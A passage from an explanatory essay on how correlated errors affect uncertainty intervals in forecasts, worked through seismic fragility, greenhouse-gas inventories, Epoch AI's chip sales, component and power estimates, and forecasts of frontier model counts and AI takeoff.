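
*Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026) quotes a rule from an EPRI guide for earthquake analysis, which is to assume a correlation of 1 for identical, redundant equipment and 0 for everything else. This rule doesn't answer the question here, because it is about physical common causes, like the floods and power cuts mentioned earlier, and not about shared estimates. Components may fail together in an earthquake even if engineers know the strength of each one exactly.

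Korlapati and colleagues work through an example with both kinds of dependence, using two identical water tanks that stand next to each other. Each tank has a median strength of 0.7 g, meaning that it has an even chance of surviving that ground acceleration. The engineers are unsure of this median, with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. They attribute 0.15 of this to causes that both tanks share, such as the material and the method of calculation, and 0.26 to each tank alone (the squares of the parts add up to the square of the total). The strength also varies at random from one earthquake to another, with a standard deviation of 0.20, of which 0.15 is common because the same ground shakes both tanks.

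The common parts make up 35% of the total variance, so ρ is 0.35, not the 1 that the rule prescribes. At an acceleration of 0.5 g, each tank has an 18% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 3% if failures are independent, 6% if ρ is 0.35, and 18% if the tanks always fail together.

If the engineers learned the true median strength of each tank, the uncertainty shared across tanks would disappear. The tanks would still shake together, and the correlation from this random part alone would be 0.56. A forecaster can separate the two kinds of dependence in an AI forecast by asking what would still link the units if every parameter were known. A power cut at several sites would still link them, while the link from uncertainty about typical utilisation would disappear.

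Little evidence supports the rule. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, reviewed earthquake records and equipment tests for the NRC and found them inadequate for measuring dependence. They recommend splitting the variance into common and independent parts, as in the tank example, but acknowledge that no data exist for setting the shares, so engineers have to judge them. The table shows their results for groups of three components, in failures per million years.

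| Group | Independent | Split into common and independent parts | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical components side by side, all fail | 1.02 | 1.15 | 4.16 |
| Three different components side by side, all fail | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Any one of three components fails | 7.79 | 6.49 | 4.34 |

Assuming full dependence is cautious when all three have to fail, but optimistic when a single failure is enough. Korlapati and colleagues similarly note that the common practice of using the weakest component to represent a whole group can understate the risk when several components are about equally strong, because each one adds another chance of failure.

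### Measurements and greenhouse gas inventories

Measurement science has no default value for ρ. JCGM's guide warns that two inputs may be significantly correlated if both depend on the same instrument, reference standard or reference data. It advises estimating the correlation by experiment where possible and otherwise from experience and general knowledge.

The guide also gives a way to avoid the problem. If a technician measures two temperatures with one imperfect thermometer, the corrected readings are correlated. But the technician can enter the thermometer's calibration error as a separate input and treat the uncorrected readings as independent. This is the hierarchical model with the cause of c as an explicit input. AI forecasters can often do the same. If they suspect a source defines utilisation generously, they can include one correction factor for the definition and give it a range,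 which may be easier to judge than a correlation.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s 2006 guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories cover errors that persist from year to year. A country calculates its emissions from a fuel such as coal by multiplying the amount burned by an emission factor, the emissions per tonne. The guidelines assume by default that an error in the emission factor is the same in the first and last year of a trend, while errors in the amount burned are unrelated between years. Countries can depart from these defaults if they have reason to.

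Suppose emissions from coal rise from 100 to 120 units. If the emission factor used for both years is uncertain by 10%, both figures may be wrong, but the increase is 20% whatever the factor is. If the amount burned is uncertain by 10% in each year separately, the uncertainty in the increase is 1.2 × 10% × √2, or about 17 percentage points. The IPCC therefore assigns a correlation to each input according to where its error comes from, instead of one value to the whole inventory. A forecaster estimating growth in AI computing could similarly treat a chip's true speed as the same in both years but allow separate errors in the number of chips.

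### When ρ remains unknown

Often neither data nor argument will determine ρ. The forecaster should then first check whether its value changes the forecast. Budnitz and colleagues suggest running the analysis with the usual assumptions, varying them to see which results change, and doing detailed work on dependence only for those results.

The simplest approach is to report each output twice, once with independent draws of the unknown parameter and once with a fully shared draw. This takes two runs of the program and no further judgement. If the results are close, the forecaster can stop there. If they differ, the reader can see how much the output depends on the assumption, but not which result is more likely.

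However, the true probability need not lie between the results from these two extremes. In the earlier example of ten models that each have a 50% chance of exceeding a compute threshold, the probability that exactly one does is 1% with independent draws and 0% with a fully shared draw, but 9% with a ρ of 0.5. A forecaster who ran only the two extremes would conclude that this outcome was very unlikely.

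The extremes of independence and perfect correlation also leave out negative dependence. When each of the ten models had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed was 40% under independence and 5% under perfect correlation. But it could be as high as 50% if no two models could pass together, perhaps because there are only enough chips for one such training run.

With different inputs, such as price and utilisation, a negative correlation may give the widest interval. In the earlier training cost example, the 90% interval was a factor of 1.8 either way with a correlation of 0. It shrinks to a single value at a correlation of 1 and widens to a factor of 2.25 at −1, because a high price then always coincides with low utilisation.

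*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes a sampling method that draws one percentile per simulated world, uses it for every input that raises the output, and uses the opposite percentile for every input that lowers it. In an example with four inputs, this raises the standard deviation of the output from 2.4 to 7.7 and more than doubles its 90th percentile.

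Another option is to put a probability distribution on ρ itself. In each simulated world, the program draws one ρ and uses it to draw the common and unit-specific components. This produces a single interval that includes the uncertainty about ρ. Using the average ρ in every world can give different results. If each of the ten models has a 50% chance of passing, the probability that none passes is 25% when ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but 9% when ρ is fixed at 0.5. The standard deviation of a total is almost the same either way, because its variance is nearly linear in ρ.

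The weakness of this method is that the distribution of ρ is itself a judgement, and the twelve disclosures in the example would barely correct a bad one. A reader who sees only the final interval can't tell how much it depends on that judgement, so the forecaster should also give the results for a few fixed values of ρ.

The most cautious option is to calculate limits that hold under any dependence whatever. For two data centres, this takes only a few steps:

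1. Each site has a 97.5% chance of an output below 56,700 H100s at full rated speed.
2. The chance that a given site exceeds this is 2.5%, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%, however the two are related.
3. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that both are below 56,700 and that their total is below about 113,000.

The 95th percentile of the total can't exceed 113,000, and by the same reasoning the 5th percentile can't be below about 43,000. A fully shared draw gives an interval of 47,000 to 105,000, so even a correlation of 1 doesn't give the highest possible 95th percentile. The total reaches that limit if both sites have their best 5% of outcomes in the same worlds, with the very best outcome at one site paired with the least good of those outcomes at the other, so that the total is at least 113,000 in all of those worlds. A fully shared draw still gives the largest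 standard deviation, because it pairs the very best outcomes with each other.

Partial knowledge of the dependence seldom rules out that pattern, though a forecaster may reasonably consider it too strange to allow for. Ferson and colleagues calculated limits for the sum of two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Knowing that their correlation was exactly zero barely narrowed the limits and made no difference in the tails. Knowing that it was 0.5 helped only slightly more, because very different patterns of dependence can have the same correlation. To get a much narrower range, the forecaster has to assume a structure, such as the hierarchical model, and defend it.

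Some statisticians would go further and give up probability distributions for fixed but unknown quantities. *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis* (Guarro, 2014) discusses their example, in which one number lies between 0.2 and 0.4, another lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. Their product must lie between 0.06 and 0.20. If a simulation draws both numbers independently, with every value in each range equally likely, the results cluster in the middle, and the 90% interval is about 0.08 to 0.17. These statisticians argue that nobody knows enough to justify this narrower range. A forecaster who uses only ranges can find the outer limits without choosing a correlation, but can't say how likely any value within them is. Guarro considers such methods practical only for relatively simple models.

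## Estimates of chip sales and computing capacity

Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales raise most of these choices in a real forecast. Few companies disclose how many AI chips they sell, so the estimates usually work backwards from money. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter for computing products and calculates

units = revenue × hardware share × chip's share of sales ÷ price per chip

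The hardware share, which excludes software and cloud services, is about 95–99%. Epoch AI estimates each chip's share of sales mainly from what Nvidia's managers say when they announce results. Multiplying the number of units of each chip by its rated speed relative to the H100 gives H100-equivalents, and multiplying the number of units by the chip's rated power gives watts.

In an invented quarter, Nvidia earns 30 billion dollars, 97% of it from hardware and 60% of that from the B200, which costs 37,200 dollars. That makes about 469,000 chips, 1.19 million H100-equivalents and 563 megawatts. If the true price is 10% lower, all three outputs are 11% higher. The inputs differ in how far such an error spreads:

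| Input | Outputs with the same error |
|---|---|
| Price of an Nvidia chip | All quarters in which the price range applies |
| Hardware share of Nvidia's revenue | All Nvidia chips, probably in all quarters |
| Profit margin of Google's supplier, Broadcom | All of Google's recent chips |
| Rated speed and rated power | All quarters of one chip |
| Revenue | One quarter, with little error for Nvidia |
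| Chip's share of sales | One quarter, with opposite errors for the other chips |

AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, doesn't report its AI chip revenue every quarter, but said the total for 2024 exceeded $5 billion. Epoch AI split about $5 billion among the four quarters, so the errors in its quarterly estimates are negatively correlated.

### One price draw or several

Epoch AI uses one price range per year for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and its successor, the H200. The range is $27,000–$35,000 for 2023, $25,000–$32,000 for 2024 and $22,000–$30,000 for 2025. In its methodology, Epoch AI doesn't say whether the simulation draws one price for the whole year or a new one each quarter.

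The quarterly results that Epoch AI published in January 2026 don't show whether the estimates use a shared price across fiscal quarters. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so the Hopper estimate for July to September 2025 combines two fiscal quarters in roughly equal parts, while the estimate for October comes from only one. If all errors were independent between fiscal quarters, the interval for July to September would be about 30% narrower, relative to its estimate, than the one for October. But both intervals extend a factor of about 1.22 above and below their estimates. A shared price could explain this, but so could a program that converts the ends of each fiscal quarter's interval to calendar quarters in proportion.

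The choice matters for a year's total. Epoch AI's medians for Hopper sales in 2024 add up to 2.67 million chips. The price range accounts for about 60% of the variance in each quarter, assuming that it is a 90% interval. This gives three possible intervals for the year:

| Assumption | 90% interval for 2024 | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent between quarters | 2.47–2.91 million | ±8% |
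| One price for the year, other errors independent | 2.34–3.06 million | ±13% |
| All errors shared | 2.28–3.14 million | ±16% |

The middle row is the most plausible. Epoch AI widened its price ranges partly because it doesn't know what share of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more per chip than chips sold alone. That share won't change much from one quarter to the next, and it probably won't change completely from one year to the next, so the yearly prices should also be correlated.

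Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for the Chinese company Huawei share the same uncertainty because they come from a single annual estimate. Epoch AI estimated sales for the year from analysts' reports, then divided the estimate and both ends of its interval by four. For example, 400,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, with a range of 350,000 to 500,000, became 100,000 per quarter, with a range of 87,500 to 125,000. Adding the low ends of the four quarters correctly gives the low end for the year, but the quarterly intervals are too narrow because they leave out the possibility that Huawei sold more in some quarters than in others.

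### The price of the GB300

Epoch AI expected the GB300, part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, to cost 10–20% more than the GB200, for which it used a range of $33,000 to $42,000. It explicitly assumed that this premium was uncorrelated with the GB200's price, and obtained a range of about $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300.

Treating both ranges as 90% intervals of log-normal distributions reproduces this result, and the same calculation works for other correlations:

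| Correlation between premium and GB200 price | 90% interval for the GB300 price (dollars) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 39,600–46,200 |
| −0.5 | 38,500–47,500 |
| 0 | 37,600–48,600 |
| 0.5 | 36,900–49,600 |
| 1 | 36,300–50,400 |

It is reasonable here to assume that the GB200's price and the GB300's premium over it are independent. The correlation could plausibly be positive, if strong demand raises both, or negative, if other reports make the GB300's price fairly certain, so that a higher GB200 price implies a smaller premium. Either way, correlation moves the ends of the interval by less than 6%, because the premium is much less uncertain than the price it multiplies.

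Drawing the GB200 and GB300 prices separately could cause a larger error in the next step. The GB300's price is the GB200's price times a premium, so the two prices have a correlation of about 0.94 even when the premium is independent. A simulation that draws the GB200 price from $33,000–42,000 and the GB300 price from $38,000–49,000 loses this correlation, and makes the GB300 cheaper than the GB200 in about 8% of simulated worlds. It also understates the uncertainty in the total number of Blackwell chips. For 1.6 million GB200s and 0.94 million GB300s, price uncertainty alone would give ±9% instead of ±12%. A program can avoid these errors by drawing the GB200 price and the premium, and multiplying them in each world.

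### Nvidia's totals

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for 100 billion dollars, excluding China. His figure for Blackwell counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately and corresponds to 3 million chips. Both totals run through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

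The Hopper total constrains the price in several years at once. Suppose that 4 million is exact and the whole difference comes from prices. If the price error is the same fraction of the range's width in every year, the forecaster should raise each year's price by about 7–9%. If the errors are independent between years, the price should rise by about 10% in 2024, when Nvidia sold the most Hopper chips, and by about 4% in 2023 and 2025. The fixed total also makes the yearly prices negatively correlated.

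Huang's figure of 4 million is a round number, so it supports only a small correction. But if he rounded to the nearest million, Nvidia can't have sold more than 4.5 million Hopper chips. The quarterly intervals imply a probability of about a third for sales above that level if all the errors are shared.

The agreement on Hopper is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its program use higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting it would have raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. It was sensible to adjust the prices using Nvidia's figure, but that figure can't then serve as an independent test of them.

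The Blackwell total is a better test, since the model missed it by about 15%. How surprising that is depends on how correlated the errors are assumed to be. The published intervals imply a probability of about one in 100,000 that the total would reach 3 million if all errors are independent between quarters and between the two Blackwell versions, but about 4% if all errors are shared. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices are too high, that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes, or that the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper. Each of these would affect several quarters in the same direction.

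### Google's chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their production. Epoch AI first estimates how much Google spends on them. It then estimates each version's manufacturing cost and derives the price from Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after that cost:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs 1,000 dollars to make sells for 2,500. Epoch AI's range for the margin is 50–65%, which changes the price by a factor of about 1.2 either way. For the two newest versions in the January 2026 data, the TPU v6e and v7, the margin accounts for about 80% of the variance in the price on a logarithmic scale. The two prices therefore have a correlation of about 0.8 if a simulation draws one margin for both chips in each simulated world and draws their manufacturing costs independently.

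Outside estimates can show which part of a price estimate is wrong. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e, v5p and v6e at $3,000, $6,000 and $4,000, close to Epoch AI's medians of $2,700, $6,000 and $4,100. But it put the v7 at $8,000, well below Epoch AI's $12,000. A wrong margin would probably have shifted all four prices, so the disagreement seems to be specific to the v7. Two other reports put the v7 at $12,000 and $13,000, which supports Epoch AI's figure.

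The split of production among TPU versions affected the estimates more than the prices did. On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model after experts it consulted said that Google switches production quickly from one version to the next. The revision raised the estimated computing capacity of all TPUs by 36%, compared with 5.28% for the number of chips and 2.73% for their total cost.

Newer versions of Google's TPU provide much more computing capacity per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, a million dollars buys about 370 v5e chips, equivalent to 73 H100s, or about 246 v6e chips, equivalent to 229 H100s. Moving spending from the v5e to the v6e triples the capacity while reducing the number of chips by a third. The revision also lowered the assumed margin, which reduces the estimated price of each chip and increases the estimated number of chips. A check against Google's spending or a disclosed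 number of chips could therefore have missed most of the error in capacity.

The published intervals probably didn't cover this error. In the revised data, treating every version and quarter as independent gives an interval of about ±9% for total TPU capacity, and even the sum of all the 95th percentiles is just 33% above the sum of the medians. If the intervals before the revision were about as wide, the 36% change was outside the range they implied under any of the usual assumptions about correlation. The speed at which production switches between versions is a shared parameter, and a forecaster who gives each quarter's split its own range can easily leave it out.

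The mix of TPU versions still affects estimates of capacity in later data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is an average of 2.5 per chip, compared with 0.93 for a v6e, so an error in the mix could considerably change the estimated growth in capacity.

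### Amazon's Trainium2

Epoch AI had little direct evidence about Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had received about 2.5 million by the end of 2025, and was "relatively confident" that the number was above 2 million. In February Amazon said it had 1.4 million, and in March Epoch AI adopted that figure.

The revision lowered the estimates for all periods together:

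| Period | January 2026 estimate | Estimate after Amazon's disclosure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 | −40% |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 | −47% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,150,000 | 650,000 | −43% |

Epoch AI had estimated a cumulative total and spread it over time, so an error in the total affected every period.

Epoch AI has also published a calculation that shows what the older evidence implied. It starts with two large data centres, which Epoch AI had studied using satellite images and statements from Amazon:

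1. New Carlisle in Indiana had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 500,000 to 1 million.
2. Madison in Mississippi had about 320,000, with an interval of 190,000 to 540,000.
3. The two sites held 70–85% of the chips used by the AI developer Anthropic.
4. Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips.

Adding the sites and dividing by both shares gives 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is just inside this interval. Independent errors at the two sites would produce an interval of almost exactly this width. If the satellite analysis had misjudged both sites by the same factor, the interval would be about 1.2 to 3.0 million. Amazon's statements about New Carlisle limit how strongly the error there can be correlated with the error at Madison, so the right interval is probably between the two.

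### Growth in total capacity

A price error that is the same percentage in every quarter doesn't change the estimated growth rate, because the rate is a ratio, but an error that affects only the newer chips does. Suppose the estimates put growth in capacity at 3.3-fold a year over three years, but the true capacity at the end was 18% higher than estimated, as Nvidia's Blackwell total suggests for that generation. The true growth rate would then be about 3.5-fold a year.

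Epoch AI's January 2026 data gave growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That interval reflects only how well a straight line fits the logarithms of the quarterly estimates. It leaves out uncertainty in the estimates themselves, including any error shared by a whole generation of chips.

The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 also describes past average growth, which may not continue. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions of capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This is below the interval, mainly because it leaves out the surge of 2023. A forecaster who had used the interval for growth after 2024 would have made the same error in the forecast for every later quarter.

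### From chips to their components

Epoch AI reuses the sales estimates in other datasets. Its *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides the same chips among companies, and Epoch AI also uses the same quarterly numbers to calculate the average computing performance buyers get per dollar. An error in the estimated number of one type of chip therefore affects several datasets that may look like separate evidence.

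The reuse goes furthest in Epoch AI's model of chip components, which estimates what share of the world's supply of three components AI chips used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The components are the advanced silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut the processors, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to the processor, and CoWoS, a process for packaging the two together. The model multiplies the number of chips by the components each one needs, allows for defective parts, and assigns the result to the earlier quarter when manufacturers probably used the components. Epoch AI runs the model with 10,000 Monte Carlo draws and notes that errors in the sales estimates carry over into its results.

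The supply side has shared parameters of its own. To estimate how many advanced wafers the manufacturer TSMC produced, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by a wafer price. For the most advanced type, called 3 nm, it uses a range of 17,000 to 22,000 dollars in all eight quarters. Estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that this price may be too low:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI (thousand 3 nm wafers) | SemiAnalysis | Difference |
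|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244 | 215 | +13% |
| Second | 302 | 285 | +6% |
| Third | 332 | 300 | +11% |
| Fourth | 400 | 385 | +4% |

All four differences have the same sign, and they average about 8%. Independent errors could produce this pattern by chance, but a common error is more likely. Epoch AI mentions its fixed price as one possible cause. Raising that price from the median of $20,000 to about $21,700 would remove the average difference and stay within the range. The remaining differences, of a few percentage points either way, may come from changes in what TSMC sold each quarter. SemiAnalysis's figures could also be too low in every quarter, and the comparison doesn't establish which source is wrong.

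The assumed wafer price affects estimates of both demand and supply. Epoch AI estimates how many unsold chips Nvidia holds by dividing the value of its inventory by the manufacturing cost per chip, which includes the wafer. A lower wafer price therefore raises the estimates of both the world's wafer supply and the number of chips in Nvidia's inventory. These effects partly cancel when calculating the AI companies' share of the supply, but only if the program uses the same randomly drawn wafer price for both.

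### Why annual totals are more certain

Epoch AI is more confident in its annual estimates of component use than in its quarterly ones. Some quarterly errors, especially errors of timing, cancel out over a year, though errors in inputs shared across quarters, such as the amount of memory per chip, don't shrink.

Epoch AI assumes that about 75% of Nvidia's 3.8 billion dollars of raw materials is for AI chips and that half of that is HBM, or about 1.4 billion dollars. It assigns 30% of this HBM to the third quarter of 2025 and 70% to the fourth. If the true split was 50–50, the estimate is too low by about 0.29 billion dollars in the third quarter, or 3% of that quarter's HBM market, and too high by the same amount in the fourth. The total for the year is unaffected. For AMD's finished chips, the program draws a share for each of three quarters and scales the shares to add up to 100%, so errors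 in the shares also cancel in the total.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the different errors combine. Suppose the year has four equal quarters, and each quarter's estimate has three kinds of error:

- a common error with a standard deviation of 5%
- an independent error of 5%
- a timing error of 8%, where the timing errors add up to zero over the year

Each quarter's estimate then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5² + 8²), or about 10.7%. For the annual total, the timing errors cancel, the independent errors average out to 2.5%, and the common error stays at 5%, so the standard deviation is √(5² + 2.5²), or about 5.6%.

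Timing errors cancel out in the annual total only if they stay within the year. Some chips sold in early 2026 used components made in 2025, and Epoch AI had to estimate how many. It also counted all the unfinished chips that Nvidia held in late January 2026 toward 2025, which probably makes the 2025 total slightly too high.

In the first quarter of 2025, the four companies that Epoch AI tracks used an estimated 99% of the world's CoWoS capacity, and in a meaningful share of simulation runs they used more than the total. But for 2025 as a whole, their use exceeded the total supply in about 0% of runs for CoWoS and 5% for HBM.

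These physical limits also help to check the sales estimates, which is one of the purposes listed in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Nvidia used an estimated 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, and the four companies together used about 90%. If the model underestimates Nvidia's sales and Nvidia actually used 15% more HBM than estimated, the four companies would have used the entire supply. A large shared error in Nvidia's numbers would therefore require another error, for example in the size of the HBM market.

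### Power use

Epoch AI calculates the power of the world's AI chips by multiplying the number of each type by its rated power, roughly the most the chip can draw continuously. Adding up its January 2026 data this way gives about 12 gigawatts, in line with the "over 10 gigawatts" in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The later correction for Trainium2 lowers this total by about half a gigawatt.

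Data centres need more power than their chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling use power too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total at roughly twice the rated power of the chips, or about 24 gigawatts in this case. Suppose the true multiplier is between 1.7 and 2.3 with 90% probability. If the same unknown multiplier applies to every site, the 90% interval for the total is about 20 to 27 gigawatts. If a simulation instead draws the multiplier separately for each of 100 equal sites, the interval narrows to about 23.3 to 24.0 gigawatts.

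The truth is closer to the shared draw when the uncertainty is about equipment that many sites buy, such as Nvidia's servers. Cooling differs more between sites because it depends on climate and building design. All sites also share the assumption that chips run at their rated power. If chips use 80% of their rated power on average, an estimate of electricity use based on rated power is 25% too high everywhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* later describes global use as "tens of gigawatts", which is too broad to show whether a multiplier of 2 is right.

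Errors in estimates of chip prices or of how many chips Nvidia sold don't affect comparisons of the chips' power efficiency. A B200 has a rated power of 1,200 watts and about 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so it needs 475 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100.

Forecasters can also estimate the number of chips at a site from its power supply. A site with 300 megawatts could run 125,000 B200 chips if the multiplier is 2, or 147,000 if it is 1.7. A wrong multiplier would shift all such estimates in the same direction. Estimates from sales revenue don't use this multiplier, so a consistent gap between the two methods would suggest that either the multiplier or the assumed chip prices are wrong.

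## Forecasts of training compute, model counts and automation dates

Regulators often decide which AI models to supervise by how much compute went into training them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They run a simulation 1,000 times, with these steps:

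1. Project the world's total compute for AI work, including both training and use.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the share of this training compute that the year's largest model uses. This sets the largest model's size.
4. Divide the training compute among size bands, each spanning a factor of ten, counting down from the largest model.
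5. Pick model sizes at random within each band until they use up the band's compute, then count the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning project that total compute will grow by a median of 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3-fold, the past growth in training compute, and 3.4-fold, Romeo Dean's forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*. They give Dean's figure three times the weight, which they call a subjective choice. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the growth factor is typically between 3.6 and 4.6. They draw the largest model's share of total compute from a log-normal distribution limited to between 5% and 50%. Models ten times as large together receive 10^k times as much compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1.

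The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The counts of models above fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the last row includes only models released that year.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

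### Why relative thresholds are more stable

A short formula explains most of these numbers. Let M be the size of the year's largest model, s its share of the year's training compute, and T the threshold. If k is 1, a band of models ten times as large gets ten times the compute, so every band contains the same number of models. The number of models released that year above T is then approximately

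ln(M ÷ T) ÷ s

With s at its median of about 16%, the formula gives 23, 32, 39 and 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in the four years from 2025. The published medians rise by 22, 32, 40 and 48 in those years.

Growth in total compute affects the count only through the logarithm of M. Doubling the training compute of 2028 would raise that year's count from 48 to about 52. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest model's compute, M ÷ T is always 10, and the count is 2.3 ÷ s, or about 15, in every year. Growth raises M and T by the same factor, so it cancels, much as a shared utilisation cancels in the ratio of two data centres' outputs.

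Kumar and Manning also test other weights for the two growth rates. Raising the weight on the faster historical rate from 10% to 50% increases the median growth factor from about 3.7 to 4.9, which roughly triples total compute by 2028. The median number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises only from 150 to 195. The number above 10^27 FLOP rises from 15 to 41, because this threshold is much closer to the compute of the largest models.

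A relative threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty about s, the largest model's share. The 90% interval for s runs from about 7% to 37%, so 2.3 ÷ s ranges from 6 to 34 models, which covers almost the whole published interval. A regulator who adopts a relative threshold can therefore expect a steady caseload but won't know whether it will be 7 models a year or 35.

### What each simulated world shares

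All 1,000 runs use the same training splits and weights, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about them. Kumar and Manning don't say whether each run draws the growth noise, the largest model's share and k once or every year.

Drawing the growth noise once for all four years, rather than separately each year, hardly affects the model counts. A single draw makes total compute in 2028 uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 either way, compared with 1.5 for yearly draws. But the cumulative count of models above 10^25 FLOP varies by only about 13 either way with a single draw and 7 with yearly draws.

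How often the largest model's share is drawn matters much more. The formula gives roughly 90 to 300 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 if each run uses one share for all four years, and roughly 125 to 240 if it draws a new share each year. The published interval of 103 to 306 is closer to the 90 to 300 range, which suggests one draw per run. However, a program that drew new shares each year and then added up the yearly percentiles would produce nearly the same interval.

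Drawing the share once per run is also better if the uncertainty is about how concentrated the industry will be. But the historical share has varied widely, from 46% in 2020 to 15% in 2022, which is evidence for a yearly component too.

If the share is the same in all years, the counts above the two thresholds rise and fall together, and the number of models above 10^26 FLOP is close to half the number above 10^25 in almost every scenario. A reader who had only the two published intervals, and paired the low end of each with the high end of the other, would get a ratio anywhere from 15% to 144%. A ratio above 100% is impossible, because every model above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25.

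Some fixed assumptions may affect the forecast more than the draws do. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to a database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones. To account for these, they also tried values of k between 0.5 and 0.7, which shift compute towards smaller models. The median count above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 then rises from 165 to 359, which is above the main interval.

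They also tried the training split from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, which assigns 70–90% of compute to training. This raises the median to 221, but the increase is probably too large, because the altered version implies 46 AI models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. Epoch AI had counted 24, and the main version implies 23.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Forecasts of automation dates add a step, from compute to what AI systems can do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) modelled the length of "takeoff", the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but he described the dependence between his parameters more openly than most forecasters do.

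The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a result, effective compute doubles. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training one to perform 20% of them would take 10,000 times less. As AI automates research, all three factors grow faster.

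Each parameter has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Davidson drew half the samples from between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive value, so no sample fell outside the range. The exception was training requirements, for which he used a distribution from an earlier report, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors. The instructions for Epoch AI's code instead describe the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which would put 10% of the draws outside the range.

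Of the default rank correlations in this Full Takeoff Model, Davidson describes the most important in words:

- A strong correlation between the growth rates of different AI investments. If spending on software research grows quickly, he expects spending on hardware research to do so too.
- A medium correlation between the training requirement for full automation and the gap between 20% and full automation. If full automation needs an unusually costly kind of training, cheaper methods may still be enough for the first 20%.
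- A medium correlation between training requirements and investment growth. With lower requirements, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster.

In 10,000 simulations, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, counting only simulations in which full automation arrived by 2100. The median date of full automation was 2043.

Davidson later thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which makes extreme outcomes too common, though he noted that the limits on each parameter have the opposite effect. He doesn't report results with all the correlations set to zero, but a simplified example suggests that the range would be narrower. In this example, software, hardware and spending contribute equally to progress, each growth rate has a standard deviation of 30% of its central value, and crossing the gap takes eight years at the central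 growth rates. The 90% interval is about 6 to 11 years if the growth rates are independent, and about 5.5 to 15 years if each pair has a correlation of 0.8.

The parameters would still depend on each other if their correlations were set to zero, because the simulation rejects any world in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. It then redraws every parameter except the training requirement. If full automation needs only 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, the gap must be smaller than 1,000. Rejecting these worlds lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

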